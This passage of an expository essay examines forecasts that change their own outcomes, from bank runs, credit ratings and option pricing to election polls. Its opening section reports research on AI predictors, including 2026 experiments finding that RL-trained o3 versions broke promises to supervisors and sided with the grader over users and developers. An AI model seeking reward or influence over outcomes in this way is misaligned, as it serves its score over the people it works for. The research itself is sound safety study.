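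Vanessa Kosoy gave a numerical example of a similar process. A machine predicts either A or B. After a prediction of A, A happens 99% of the time, and after a prediction of B, B always happens. The machine assumes that its predictions have no effect and predicts B as often as it believes B occurs. If it predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so it predicts B slightly more often, and this continues until it always predicts B. The difference of one percentage point in how people respond decides the result, even though nothing in the learning rule favours influence.

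Developers can deal with part of the problem by controlling which forecasts they reward. If they act on a forecast and then reward the model because it came true, they encourage self-fulfilling forecasts. They can avoid this by leaving every training forecast unread until the event has happened. This is the basic idea of consequence-invariant training, in which developers never reward, penalise or select a predictor based on the effects of its deployed predictions.

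A model that can deduce that self-fulfilling forecasts exist still needs a reason to choose one. It would have one if training had taught it to pursue a good score wherever it could get one. The objection that a superintelligent model could deduce from general knowledge that such forecasts exist, even if it had never encountered one in training, is therefore incomplete. In an extreme and far-fetched version of this objection, a model asked to complete a text allows for the possibility that a hostile AI has filled the solar system with completions designed to corrupt it. Such completions would be so numerous that the model assigns one of them the highest probability, writes it and corrupts itself.

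### The 2026 experiments on reward-seeking

Recent work on other tasks suggests that reinforcement learning can teach something like this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, giving each copy an opposite account of the grader's preferences, and compared how the copies behaved.

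In one test, a model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when, according to the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side with the grader over users and developers more often, though the strength of the trend varied by test.

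The result may not hold for all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the effect did not appear in an attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked it against reinforcement learning runs on several models. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that sufficiently diverse training could make reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at the start.

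Neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues studied forecasters, so any application to forecasting is an inference. If variety encourages reward-seeking, a general-purpose model asked for forecasts is more likely to seek influence on outcomes than a small model trained only on resolved questions. The general model would also have to believe that a grader will score its published forecasts against real outcomes, and have enough information about its readers to predict how they will react.

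## Bank runs, credit ratings and market prices

Finance has some of the best-studied examples of forecasts that change their own outcomes, because depositors, lenders and traders often act on a forecast within hours or days and leave records of what they did. Financial forecasters also have very different incentives. A rating agency wants a good track record, while an investor may profit simply because a price moves.

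### Merton's bank

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, illustrated the idea with an invented bank. The Last National Bank is sound in 1932, but depositors begin queuing to withdraw their money because of a rumour that it is insolvent. No bank can repay all its depositors at once, so the rumour comes true when enough of them believe it. The queues grow, and the bank fails.

Merton doesn't say who started the rumour, so we can't tell whether its influence was sought. A rival banker who made it up would have chosen it for its effect, unlike a depositor who repeated it because he believed it. Merton was more interested in how the prophet then points to the failed bank as proof of having been right from the start. Merton called the result a "reign of error".

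### Two accurate forecasts for the same depositors

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed that depositors who ruin a sound bank may each be acting sensibly. In their model, ordinary deposit contracts have several equilibria (outcomes in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behavior), and one of these is a run. They shared the 2022 Nobel prize with Ben Bernanke, who had documented the damage that bank failures did in the Great Depression. The model's several equilibria were the subject of Dybvig's prize lecture, *Multiple Equilibria* (2022).

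*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives an example in which 100 depositors each put $1 in a bank. The bank invests the $100 in long-term loans, which pay $2 per dollar if held to maturity but only $1 if sold early. Twenty-five depositors will turn out to need their money early. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early, and those who wait share whatever is left.

If only those 25 withdraw, the bank sells $32 of loans. The remaining $68 grows to $136, so the 75 patient depositors get $1.81 each and are right to wait. But every further early withdrawal takes $1.28 out of the bank. If a share w of the depositors withdraws early, each of the others receives

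2(1 − 1.28w)/(1 − w).

This is less than $1.28 once w is above 56.25%.

| Early withdrawals | Loans sold early | Left for each depositor who waits | Best choice for a patient depositor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $32.00 | $1.81 | Wait |
| 40 | $51.20 | $1.63 | Wait |
| 50 | $64.00 | $1.44 | Wait |
| 60 | $76.80 | $1.16 | Withdraw |
| 70 | $89.60 | $0.69 | Withdraw |
| 79 or more | $100.00 | Nothing | Withdraw |

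Suppose a newspaper forecasts the share of depositors who will withdraw early, and everybody believes it. Only the 25 withdraw if the forecast is below 56.25%, but all 100 do if it is above that. Forecasts of 25% and 100% are therefore both exactly right, but depositors receive at most $100 in total after a forecast of 100%, compared with $168 after a forecast of 25%.

The response is constant on each side of the threshold, so a forecaster needs to correct an error only once. A first forecast of 50% leads to a second of 25%, and a first forecast of 60% leads to one of 100%. Even the *Herald*, which chose by expected score, would have no preference between 25% and 100%, because each outcome is certain once the newspaper publishes the matching forecast. A newspaper that wanted only to be accurate would influence the bank incidentally, and its first guess would determine whether the bank survived.

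According to Diamond, an unexpected run can begin only with something that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen. A newspaper story about a bank's poor performance could start a run even if many readers knew it was wrong, because they might expect other readers to act on it.

A bank can prevent this by refusing to pay more than 25 early withdrawals. Patient depositors then get $1.81 whatever the others do, so no forecast gives them a reason to withdraw early. Government deposit insurance also works, and it still lets people who need their money early withdraw it when there are more of them than usual. Merton reports that an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s and 2,276 a year around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after the federal government introduced deposit insurance, the average was 28. Congress passed other banking laws in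 the same period and the economy recovered, so the whole fall can't be attributed to insurance.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Deposit insurance did little to prevent the run on Silicon Valley Bank, because more than 90% of its deposits were uninsured. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had lost about $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and would try to raise new capital. Some venture capital firms advised the companies they had funded to move their money, and the alarm spread through private messages and social media. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March. The bank expected them to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day, but regulators closed it first.

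Most of these messages were not forecasts. The bank was disclosing a loss that had already happened, and the investors were giving advice. The investors wanted people to withdraw in order to protect their money, not to make a prediction come true.

Silicon Valley Bank's credit rating was the closest thing to a published forecast in this case. The bank tried to raise capital partly because Moody's had warned it of a possible downgrade, and Moody's lowered the rating on 8 March. The rating's influence looks incidental, since the bank's losses were real and a downgrade would have been reasonable even if nobody had reacted to it. The losses also make the case less clear than Merton's example of the Last National Bank, which would have survived without the rumour, because Silicon Valley Bank might have failed anyway, only more slowly.

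### How a credit rating can make itself accurate

A credit rating is a forecast of how likely a borrower is to default. Many loan contracts contain rating triggers, clauses that raise the interest rate or otherwise worsen the terms if the borrower's rating falls. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) cites a 2002 Moody's survey in which 87.5% of firms reported having rating triggers.

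In Manso's model, a firm's cash flow varies at random, and its interest payments rise when its rating falls. The owners choose when to default, and their best plan is to do so the first time cash flow falls to a certain threshold. The rating agency wants only to be accurate, so each rating must match the firm's probability of default over a set period.

A lower rating raises a firm's interest payments, so its owners default at a higher level of cash flow. That makes default within the period more likely, which lowers the accurate rating. A higher rating has the opposite effect. Manso proves that there is always at least one equilibrium, a combination of rating policy and default threshold in which the ratings are accurate and the owners have no reason to change their plan. Often there are several. Ratings are equally accurate in the "soft" equilibrium, where they are high and firms default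 late, and in the "tough" one, where they are low and firms default early.

Manso gives a numerical example of a firm whose cash flow tends to return to 1 a year. The firm pays 0.75 a year in after-tax interest with the higher of two ratings and 1.3 with the lower. It gets the lower rating if its chance of default is at least 20%. The example has three equilibria. If bankruptcy destroys a fifth of the firm's value, expected bankruptcy losses are about 10% of the firm's value in the tough equilibrium and almost nothing in the soft one.

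These results hold only for certain firms. There is only one equilibrium if the firm's cash flow has no normal level to return to and changes by random percentages, as in a common model of share prices, or if the interest it pays doesn't depend on its rating.

An agency that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the soft equilibrium to the tough one, so it would reach either one without aiming for it. Manso's method for calculating the equilibria shows how this could happen. The method starts with the most lenient ratings possible, works out when the owners would default, assigns accurate ratings to match, and repeats these steps until it settles at the soft equilibrium. Starting with the harshest ratings leads to the tough one instead. This is much like retraining a model on the outcomes of its last version, and the influence is incidental for the same reason.

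Rating agencies have struggled with this circularity. The energy company Enron had several rating triggers when it collapsed in 2001. A few days later, Standard & Poor's explained why it usually left triggers out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". But a firm with triggers is less safe than an otherwise equal firm without them, and the agency corrected its position in 2004.

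In 2002, Moody's instead began testing whether firms could survive if their rating triggers went off. Manso points out that a firm can fail such a test and still be safe at the soft equilibrium. If the agency downgrades it for failing, the firm may default, and the downgrade will look justified.

Manso proposes that each firm pay its rating agency a small fee for as long as the firm survives. The agency would still put accuracy first, but among accurate policies it would choose the one that helps firms survive longest. The fee is meant to make the agency seek this influence. Agencies already get their fees from the firms they rate, which critics see as a source of bias. Manso accepts the concern but argues that the new fee would do little harm if it were small compared with the value of the agency's reputation.

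Competition between agencies can also turn incidental influence into sought influence. Suppose two agencies each want to be more accurate than the other, and the interest the firm pays depends on the lower of its two ratings. If both start at the soft equilibrium, one can switch to tough ratings. The firm then pays more interest and defaults sooner, which makes the tough ratings accurate and the rival's wrong. Only the tough equilibrium survives this competition. If interest depends on the higher rating, only the soft one survives. The wording of a contract may therefore decide which accurate forecast comes true, and contracts vary. Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts with rating triggers, of which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

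### An agency that counts its own effect

Manso's agency has to match its ratings to the probability of default. *An Equilibrium Theory of Credit Rating* (Holden, Natvik and Vigier, 2014) describes an agency that just wants its predictions to come true. It earns a point for a good rating if the firm survives and for a bad rating if the firm defaults. Creditors see the rating and decide whether to extend their loans, and the firm defaults if more of them want their money back than it can pay. Like the depositors in Diamond's bank, each creditor has to guess what the others will do.

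In the model, creditors are hard to persuade to stay when cash is scarce. A good rating doesn't change their behaviour, but a sufficiently bad one makes more of them leave. The agency therefore favours bad ratings, and gives them to some firms that an independent observer with the same information would have rated good. When cash is plentiful, good ratings keep some firms in business and bad ratings change nothing, so the agency is too generous.

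The effect can be small. Suppose that a firm with no rating survives if it can repay at least 65% of its creditors at once. If creditors' estimates of that percentage can be wrong by up to 100 points and the agency's by up to 120, solving the model's equations shows that a bad rating raises the requirement to about 68%. The agency gives a bad rating whenever its own estimate is below about 66.6%, whereas the independent observer would draw the line at 65%. (These errors are enormous, but the model only works if both sides' estimates can be wrong by more than 50 points.)

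For firms that the agency estimates at between 65% and 68%, either rating is more likely than not to come true if issued. The agency picks the rating with the better chance, so its choice depends on how each would affect creditors. The influence is therefore sought, as it was when the *Herald* rejected 60%. Holden and colleagues prove that when ratings affect default in this way, the agency's ratings come true more often than the independent observer's would, so an excellent track record may partly reflect the agency's power over the firms it rates.

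They also disagree with Manso about whether agencies should favour the firms they rate. If creditors know about the bias, they discount good ratings and take bad ones more seriously, because such an agency would give a bad rating only if it had alarming information. Defaults then rise on average. The disagreement is largely about how people respond to ratings. Manso treats the response as fixed, which is realistic when a contract sets the interest rate by formula. Holden and colleagues let creditors consider the agency's motives, which makes more sense for lenders deciding whether to renew a loan.

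A laboratory experiment gives Manso some support. Bayona, Peia and Vlahu, in *Credit ratings and investments*, compared markets with and without a rating agency and found that ratings strongly affected where participants invested. When investment affected firms' results, ratings worked mainly by changing participants' beliefs about one another, and less by changing their beliefs about the firms. Inflated ratings helped participants coordinate and tended to improve results. By contrast, in the model in *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments* (Goldstein and Huang, 2020), an agency that inflates its ratings can make the economy less efficient, because creditors' responses change what firms invest in.

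The evidence from real agencies doesn't settle whether they seek influence. Manso cites a finding by Kraft that agencies are reluctant to downgrade borrowers whose contracts have rating triggers. An agency might hold back to keep the borrower from failing, which would be sought influence, or because the higher rating is accurate as long as it stays in place. Holden and colleagues cite a finding by Griffin and Tang that rating standards became markedly stricter in April 2007, as a recession approached. This fits an agency that favours bad ratings when cash is scarce, but it also fits one that had been too generous and was correcting its ratings.

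### Testing reflexivity

The investor George Soros has long argued that markets are reflexive, meaning that traders try to understand a company but their beliefs also change it. For example, a high share price lets a company raise money cheaply and expand, and the expansion then seems to justify the price. Stated this loosely, the idea can explain any price history, because it can treat a continued rise as belief reinforcing itself and a fall as a correction of that belief.

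Researchers can test the claim if they split it into two steps. The first is that opinions move prices even when they carry no news about the company, and the second is that the new prices change the company's condition. To test the first step, they need a rating or price whose importance changes for a reason unrelated to the company.

Manso describes two such cases. In 2005, Lehman Brothers changed how its bond indices classified bonds on which the rating agencies disagreed. This moved some bonds from high yield to investment grade, and Chen and colleagues found an unusual rise in their prices. Kisgen and Strahan found that after American regulators certified the ratings of another agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, yields fell for firms that Dominion rated more highly than the other certified agencies did. A lower yield means that the firm can borrow more cheaply.

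In both cases, a rule changed how much a rating mattered, so the price changes are good evidence that ratings have influence beyond the information in them. If the agency issued the rating before anyone knew of the rule change, that influence was incidental, because the agency can't have chosen the rating for an effect it did not foresee.

Ordinary price reactions are harder to interpret. Hand, Holthausen and Leftwich found that bond and share prices fell on average when credit analysts announced a downgrade, but a downgrade usually contains news. In 1982, Moody's began to divide its grades more finely, so that an A-rated firm became A1, A2 or A3, and Kliger and Sarig found that yields moved in the direction the new labels implied. The firms hadn't changed, but investors had learned more about what Moody's thought of them, and that information could have moved prices even if ratings had no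 other effect.

There is less evidence for the second step. Kisgen found that ratings affect firms' own financing decisions. But none of these results shows that a better rating made a firm less likely to default, which the full loop in Manso's model requires.

### Option prices and the Black–Scholes formula

The best-known claim that a theory changed market prices concerns options. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, by a certain date. In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such an option should cost. Leaving out interest, it is

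C = S·N(d₁) − K·N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + σ²T/2]/(σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T. C is the option's price, S the share price, K the strike price, T the time left in years, and N the cumulative normal distribution. The remaining quantity, σ, is the share's volatility, or how much its price tends to move in a year. Traders can look up everything except the volatility.

Traders can also use the formula in reverse to calculate the volatility that an option's market price implies. Volatility is a property of the share, so all options on one share that expire on the same date should imply the same figure. Suppose a share costs $100 and two call options on it expire in three months. The first has a strike price of $100 and costs $3.99, which implies a volatility of 20%. The second has a strike price of $110 and costs $2.50, which implies 30%. At 20% it would be worth only $0.95. A trader who trusts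 the formula sells the second option and buys the first to limit the risk. If enough traders do this, the two prices move until they imply the same volatility, as the formula predicts.

Black sold sheets of theoretical prices that traders used in this way. MacKenzie (2003) reports in *An Equation and Its Worlds* that the formula fitted prices only roughly at first. Black and Scholes found systematic mispricing in the New York options market, and prices on the Chicago exchange, which opened in 1973, were initially even further from the formula. By the second half of the 1970s, the gaps in Chicago were too small to matter economically. The fit has become worse again since the stock market crash of 1987.

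The formula also helped to make its own assumptions true. It assumed that traders could borrow freely to buy shares, which American rules prohibited. Regulators later let options dealers borrow the full cost of the shares they held as a hedge, provided that the number of shares was close to what the theory recommended. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, conclude that option theory did not discover an existing pattern in prices. It succeeded because markets changed to fit its assumptions and because traders used it. MacKenzie's name for this strong kind of influence is Barnesian performativity, which a handbook chapter, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), treats as a new name for Merton's idea. (Robert C. Merton, who also helped to develop the theory, is the sociologist's son.)

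A simpler explanation is that the formula was correct all along and traders took a few years to learn it. MacKenzie replies that the fit got worse after 1987, which shouldn't happen if the formula is simply true. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that using the formula caused the earlier improvement. Mixon (2009) argues that traders were already valuing and hedging options in similar ways before the formula refined their methods, and that the boom in trading didn't transform every aspect of pricing. Mixon attributes the boom mainly to the new exchanges and thinks the theory contributed less. MacKenzie also accepts that new technology helped to lower trading costs.

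Small gaps between the formula's price and the market price are hard to measure. In exchange records that the economist Mark Rubinstein studied, the same option on Polaroid shares traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50, a range of about 7%, while the share price stayed at $37.50.

Not every formula could have had this success. If Black and Scholes had mistakenly doubled every price, anyone buying options at those prices would have kept losing money, and others would have profited by selling to them. Traders' belief in a formula can move prices towards it for a while, but they will keep using it only if it doesn't lose them money.

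The formula's influence on option prices was incidental when Black and Scholes chose it, because they derived it from a theory of how markets should behave and not from its effect on traders. Traders kept using the formula because it worked, and it may have worked partly because their own trades moved prices toward its predictions. Nobody knows whether they would have kept it without that effect, so this part of the case is undecidable.

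### Forecasters who profit from the price

A share analyst may want to be right, or may own the shares and want the price to rise. Suppose a share would trade at $30 without a forecast, and an analyst's published target moves the price a fifth of the way from $30 to the target. A target of $40, for example, would raise the price to $32. An analyst who is penalised for squared error and has no other interest in the share publishes $30, the only target that equals the resulting price.

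Now suppose the analyst owns 1,000 shares and loses $10 in future earnings for each squared dollar of error. If the target is x dollars above $30, the price rises by 0.2x and the shares gain 200x. The target is too high by 0.8x, which costs 10(0.8x)², or 6.4x². The analyst's profit is therefore

200x − 6.4x²,

which is highest when x is about 15.63. The analyst publishes a target of $45.63, and the price rises to $33.13. The shares gain about $3,125, and the error costs half of that. With twice as many shares, the analyst would exaggerate twice as much.

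This influence is sought. The analyst accepts a worse score in return for a profit on the shares, whereas the *Herald* gained only through its score. Changing the scoring rule can increase the penalty for exaggeration, but some incentive to exaggerate will remain as long as the analyst owns the shares and can move the price.

Warren Buffett is a harder case, because investors treat purchases by his company, Berkshire Hathaway, as forecasts. Suppose Berkshire buys shares in a company at $30 and its purchases raise the price to $33. Other investors may still reasonably buy at $33, since Buffett chose this company over many others and probably expects it to gain more than 10%. Their purchases raise the price further. If Buffett would have bought the shares without any followers, the influence is incidental. If the purchase made sense only because others would copy it, the influence is sought.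 Berkshire profits in both cases, so its profit can't be used to tell whether the influence was sought. If the company's earnings then disappoint, the price falls back, and the forecast fulfils itself only for a while.

Buffett's warnings may even be self-defeating, according to an argument in recent legal scholarship. Private equity firms raise money from investors to buy mostly private companies. If Buffett calls private equity overvalued, some investors leave and the value of these firms falls, so the warning seems to come true. But with less money to invest, the firms buy only their best prospects, which raises the return on new investments.

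Suppose, using invented numbers, that private equity firms can buy five companies with expected returns of 20%, 16%, 12%, 8% and 4%, and that the stock market returns 13%. If the firms have enough money to buy all five, they earn 12% on average, and Buffett is right that they will do worse than the market. If his warning drives away two-fifths of the money, they buy only the best three and earn 16%. Buffett then looks wrong, although his warning was correct when he gave it.

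This kind of effect lowers a forecast's accuracy, so a forecaster who wanted a good record would have no reason to seek it. Buffett would seek it only if he had some other aim, such as buying into private equity cheaply once others had left. The argument is theoretical and assumes that private equity firms can tell good prospects from bad ones. Many other things also affect their returns, including how much money and talent enter the industry. The self-defeating effect may not last, because investors who had seen it happen a few times would learn to come back sooner.

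## Election forecasts and voting

Voters react to forecasts for more varied reasons than investors who heed a warning from Buffett, all of whom want a better return. Some voters like to back the likely winner, some rally to whoever is behind, and some stay home because the race looks decided. Donors, campaign managers and reporters also use forecasts to decide which races to spend money and time on. Some of these reactions can therefore make the predicted outcome more likely while others make it less likely, and the election result shows only the net effect.

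### Bandwagons and underdogs

Herbert Simon's 1954 paper showed that a public election forecast can be accurate even when voters change sides in response to it. In Simon's model, a published forecast changes people's expectations about who will win. There is a bandwagon effect if people are more likely to vote for a candidate they expect to win, and an underdog effect if they are less likely to. A candidate's share of the vote then depends on both the forecast and how people would have voted without one.

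Here is a straight-line version with invented numbers. Suppose a candidate would get 54% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and

actual share = 54 + b × (forecast share − 50).

The influence slope b is positive for a bandwagon effect and negative for an underdog effect. If b is 0.2, publishing a forecast of 54% produces a result of 54.8%, and the accurate forecast is 55%. If b is −0.2, publishing 54% produces a result of 53.2%, and the accurate forecast is about 53.3%.

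In this version, an accurate forecast can widen or narrow a lead but can't change the winner as long as b is below one, because it divides the candidate's distance from 50% by 1 − b. A false forecast can make the leading candidate lose. For example, if b is 0.2 and a candidate would get 51% with no published forecast, a pollster who publishes 44% lowers the candidate's share to 49.8%.

Voters can also respond by staying home, and donors and reporters can turn to other races. The table lists possible reactions to a forecast that one candidate is well ahead.

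| Reaction | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Voters switch to the leader (bandwagon) | Fulfils it |
| Voters switch to the trailing candidate (underdog) | Defeats it |
| The leader's supporters stay home | Defeats it |
| The trailing candidate's supporters stay home | Fulfils it |
| Donors and reporters give up on the trailing candidate | Fulfils it |
| The leader's donors and volunteers turn to closer races | Defeats it |

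Little direct evidence supports the last two rows. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) cites studies which found that close elections attract more campaign spending, more contact between parties and voters, and more news coverage. But those elections really were close, so the studies don't show how much the forecasts added to these effects.

### Win probabilities in a survey and a game

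Forecasters can report a candidate's expected share of the vote or chance of winning. If the expected share is 52%, with a standard error of 2 points, the chance of winning is about 84%. The chance of winning makes the same race sound much more decided.

In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) asked 4,151 members of a national survey panel to read about an imaginary Senate race in which one candidate shared their views. Some people saw that candidate's expected vote share, some saw the equivalent chance of winning, and some saw both. On average, people who saw the chance of winning were 7 points more certain of the result, on a 100-point scale, than those who saw the vote share. The gap was widest when their candidate was ahead.

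| Forecast shown | Vote share people expected | Chance of winning people estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

Among people who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave almost the same number when asked for the vote share, apparently mistaking one figure for the other.

The survey revealed little about turnout, because around 93% of people said they would vote whichever forecast they saw. So the researchers ran a voting game with 1,171 people from an online panel. Each player had $15 and belonged to one of two teams. A player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost, and could pay $1 to vote for it. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a vote share and a win probability that supposedly came from a poll of the players but were random.

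Moving the win probability 20 points away from even odds lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and moving it 40 points away lowered voting by 6.9 points. Vote shares had no detectable effect. Their estimated effect per point was nearly as large as that of the win probability, but it was far less certain because the shares ranged only from 40% to 60%.

Lower turnout changes a result only if one side loses more votes than the other. Westwood and colleagues found no sign in the game that leading and trailing teams reacted differently. Suppose two candidates each have 1,000 supporters, 600 of whom would vote, and a forecast gives one candidate a 70% chance of winning. If the forecast keeps 34 of each candidate's voters at home, the race is still tied. If only the favourite's voters react, the favourite trails 566 to 600. With an uncertainty of 3 points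 in the vote share, the favourite's chance of winning drops from 50% to about 31%, so the 70% forecast is badly self-defeating.

Westwood and colleagues suggest that the reaction may have been lopsided in 2016, when forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of beating Donald Trump. The websites that published win probabilities had mostly left-leaning audiences, and Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2% and Wisconsin by 0.8%. The argument is plausible, but it relies on results from an artificial game. In their closest evidence from real elections, people who expected one candidate to win "by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote, but such people may differ from others in many ways.

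Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the survey showed people to be underconfident. In one sense it did, since people who saw an 87% chance of winning estimated it at only 70%. But people who saw the vote share estimated the chance at 60%, so the win probability still made the race look more decided. It also gave people a much worse idea of the margin.

Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen found a similar gap in beliefs in their experiments, but no significant effect on whether people intended to vote. Their sample was only about 850 people, so they could easily have missed an effect of one or two percentage points, which would be enough to decide a state as close as Michigan. But voters hear about a presidential race for months, so the format of one number probably wouldn't change many of their plans.

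### Polls shown to real voters

Gerber and colleagues ran their experiments during real elections. In 2010 they surveyed registered voters in 13 states that were electing governors. Half saw the closest recent poll for their state, and half saw the least close one. The average lead was 2.3 points in the close polls and 16.3 points in the others. After the election, the researchers checked official records to see which of the 6,705 respondents had voted.

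The polls changed beliefs. People who saw a close poll expected a margin 2.8 points narrower than people who saw the other poll did. They also raised their estimate of the chance that fewer than 100 votes would decide the race by about 2.5 points more. Most people greatly overestimated this chance to begin with. The median guess was 10%, but only about 0.1% of governors' races since 1950 had been that close. Turnout was 71.9% among people who saw the close poll and 72.1% among those who saw the other one.

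This experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, so the researchers ran a larger one in 2014. They sent postcards showing either a close poll or a less close one to about 80,000 households in seven states. Turnout was 53.8% in households that got the close poll and 53.5% in the others. That difference could easily be chance, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out an effect of more than about 0.8 points. In the earlier example with 1,000 supporters on each side, a drop of 0.8 points among the favourite's supporters alone would lower the favourite's chance from 50% to about 46%, not to 31%. The weakness of the 2014 experiment is that the researchers didn't measure recipients' beliefs, and some people probably threw the postcard away unread.

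Gerber and colleagues also looked for a bandwagon effect in the 2010 data and found no evidence that Democrats won more votes when a poll was better for them. Combining the two experiments, they estimate that voters' own beliefs account for no more than 13% of the tendency for closer elections to have higher turnout. They suspect that much of the rest comes from campaigns working harder in close races, but they didn't test this.

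### French voters who already knew the result

Until 2005, French Polynesia and the French territories in and around the Americas voted on the same Sunday as mainland France but several hours behind it. At 8 p.m. in Paris, television channels announced forecasts based on exit polls and early counts. These forecasts were typically within 0.3 points of each candidate's final share. It was then 9 a.m. in French Polynesia, so most people there could find out who had won before they voted. A reform moved voting in these western territories to Saturday.

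In *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015) compared the 2002 and 2007 presidential elections. Turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the western territories and from 55% to 64% in the eastern ones, which had always voted before the forecasts came out. The researchers estimate that knowing the result had lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points.

Only nine territories contribute to that estimate. When Morton and colleagues added mainland France and the elections back to 1981, their estimates ranged from about 6 to 14 points, depending on how they allowed for trends in turnout. They found no significant effect in parliamentary elections, where the local seat was still undecided when people voted, and this supports their explanation. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* reports a smaller drop, of 3 to 4 points, after Belgian and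 Swiss media released exit polls while French polling stations were still open.

Morton and colleagues also found that, among people who voted, those who knew the forecast were more likely to choose the expected winner, and they interpreted this as bandwagon voting. However, it is hard to tell from territory-wide totals whether people switched to the winner or the loser's supporters stayed home.

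Neither reaction could have changed who became president. The western territories had about 826,000 registered voters in 2007, and 11% of them is roughly 91,000 people, far fewer than the winner's lead of 2.2 million votes in the rest of France. Turnout in the west was so sensitive to the forecast because the race was already over.

### Why the estimates differ

In a standard model of turnout that Westwood and colleagues describe, a person votes if

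P × B + D > C,

where P is the chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit of winning, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty and C is the cost of voting. In the game, C was $1, a deciding vote was worth $4, and players had little reason to feel any duty to an invented team, so P mattered a great deal. In a real election, many people have a D well above C and vote however the race looks. Others would stay home even in a close race. A forecast can change the behaviour only of people near the borderline.

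The forecasts also changed expectations by different amounts. French voters in the west went from not knowing the result to being almost certain of it, while the American polls shifted the expected margin by less than three points. Players in the game saw their forecast just before deciding and had no other news about the contest, but American voters could see many other polls.

How a forecast reaches people may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Westwood and colleagues cite an experiment in which telephone calls about a close poll raised turnout but postcards did not. Gerber and colleagues cite a telephone experiment in Massachusetts that found no overall effect.

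Gerber and colleagues gave their polls to scattered individuals, so campaigns, reporters and most neighbours never saw them. A forecast that everybody sees could also affect turnout through those other people. The field experiments are therefore good evidence that an ordinary poll has little effect on the person who reads it, but weaker evidence about the total effect of a widely seen forecast. The polls also reported vote shares, whereas prediction markets publish win probabilities.

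### Market odds in the 2026 midterms

Traders on a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and people usually read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance. An error on the night of the 2018 US midterm elections provided an accidental test of whether forecasts affect these prices. FiveThirtyEight's live forecast misread partial counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House. Their odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and US government bond yields also rose briefly. Westwood and colleagues see this as evidence that traders followed the forecast, though some may have misread the same counts themselves.

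Market odds were much more prominent in the 2026 midterms. Lang and Price (2026) report in *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets* that by the end of September traders had bet more than $220 million on congressional races on Kalshi and Polymarket, compared with $92 million in the whole 2024 cycle. The two companies posted race "projections" on social media, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation*. Polymarket also partners with Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, and rival markets have similar deals with CNN, CNBC and Fox.

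Lang and Price report that the top 1% of accounts on Polymarket's international platform accounted for 70% of its congressional betting. Such concentration doesn't by itself make the odds wrong. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, analysed Kalshi's records from 2024 and found that people with more than 100 trades made up 93% of the volume. These traders' choice between Republicans and Democrats was unrelated to the politics of their home areas, and Kalshi's prices were more accurate than leading poll-based forecasts of the presidential race. Crane and Strumpf also cite Zitzewitz's *Are Prediction Markets Politically Biased?* (2026), which found no general tendency to overprice candidates of the left or right.

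Small markets are less reliable. Kalshi's contracts on 24 House districts in 2024 drew less than $250,000 in total, and FiveThirtyEight's forecasts were more accurate. According to *Building the truth machine*, the gap between the highest price buyers will pay and the lowest price sellers will accept exceeds 20% of their midpoint in most political markets. If buyers offer 44 cents and sellers ask 56 cents, one small purchase can raise the latest price from 44 to 56 cents even though nobody has learned anything new about the race.

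In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested how long such price changes last. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a site whose users bet with a currency that they could convert only into charitable donations at the time. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly raised the price by five points, lowered it by five points or left the market alone. Each change cost them at most about $2. The price gap between raised and lowered markets was ten points at first, 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 points after 60 days. Prices returned towards their old level faster in markets that had more traders or a forecast published elsewhere.

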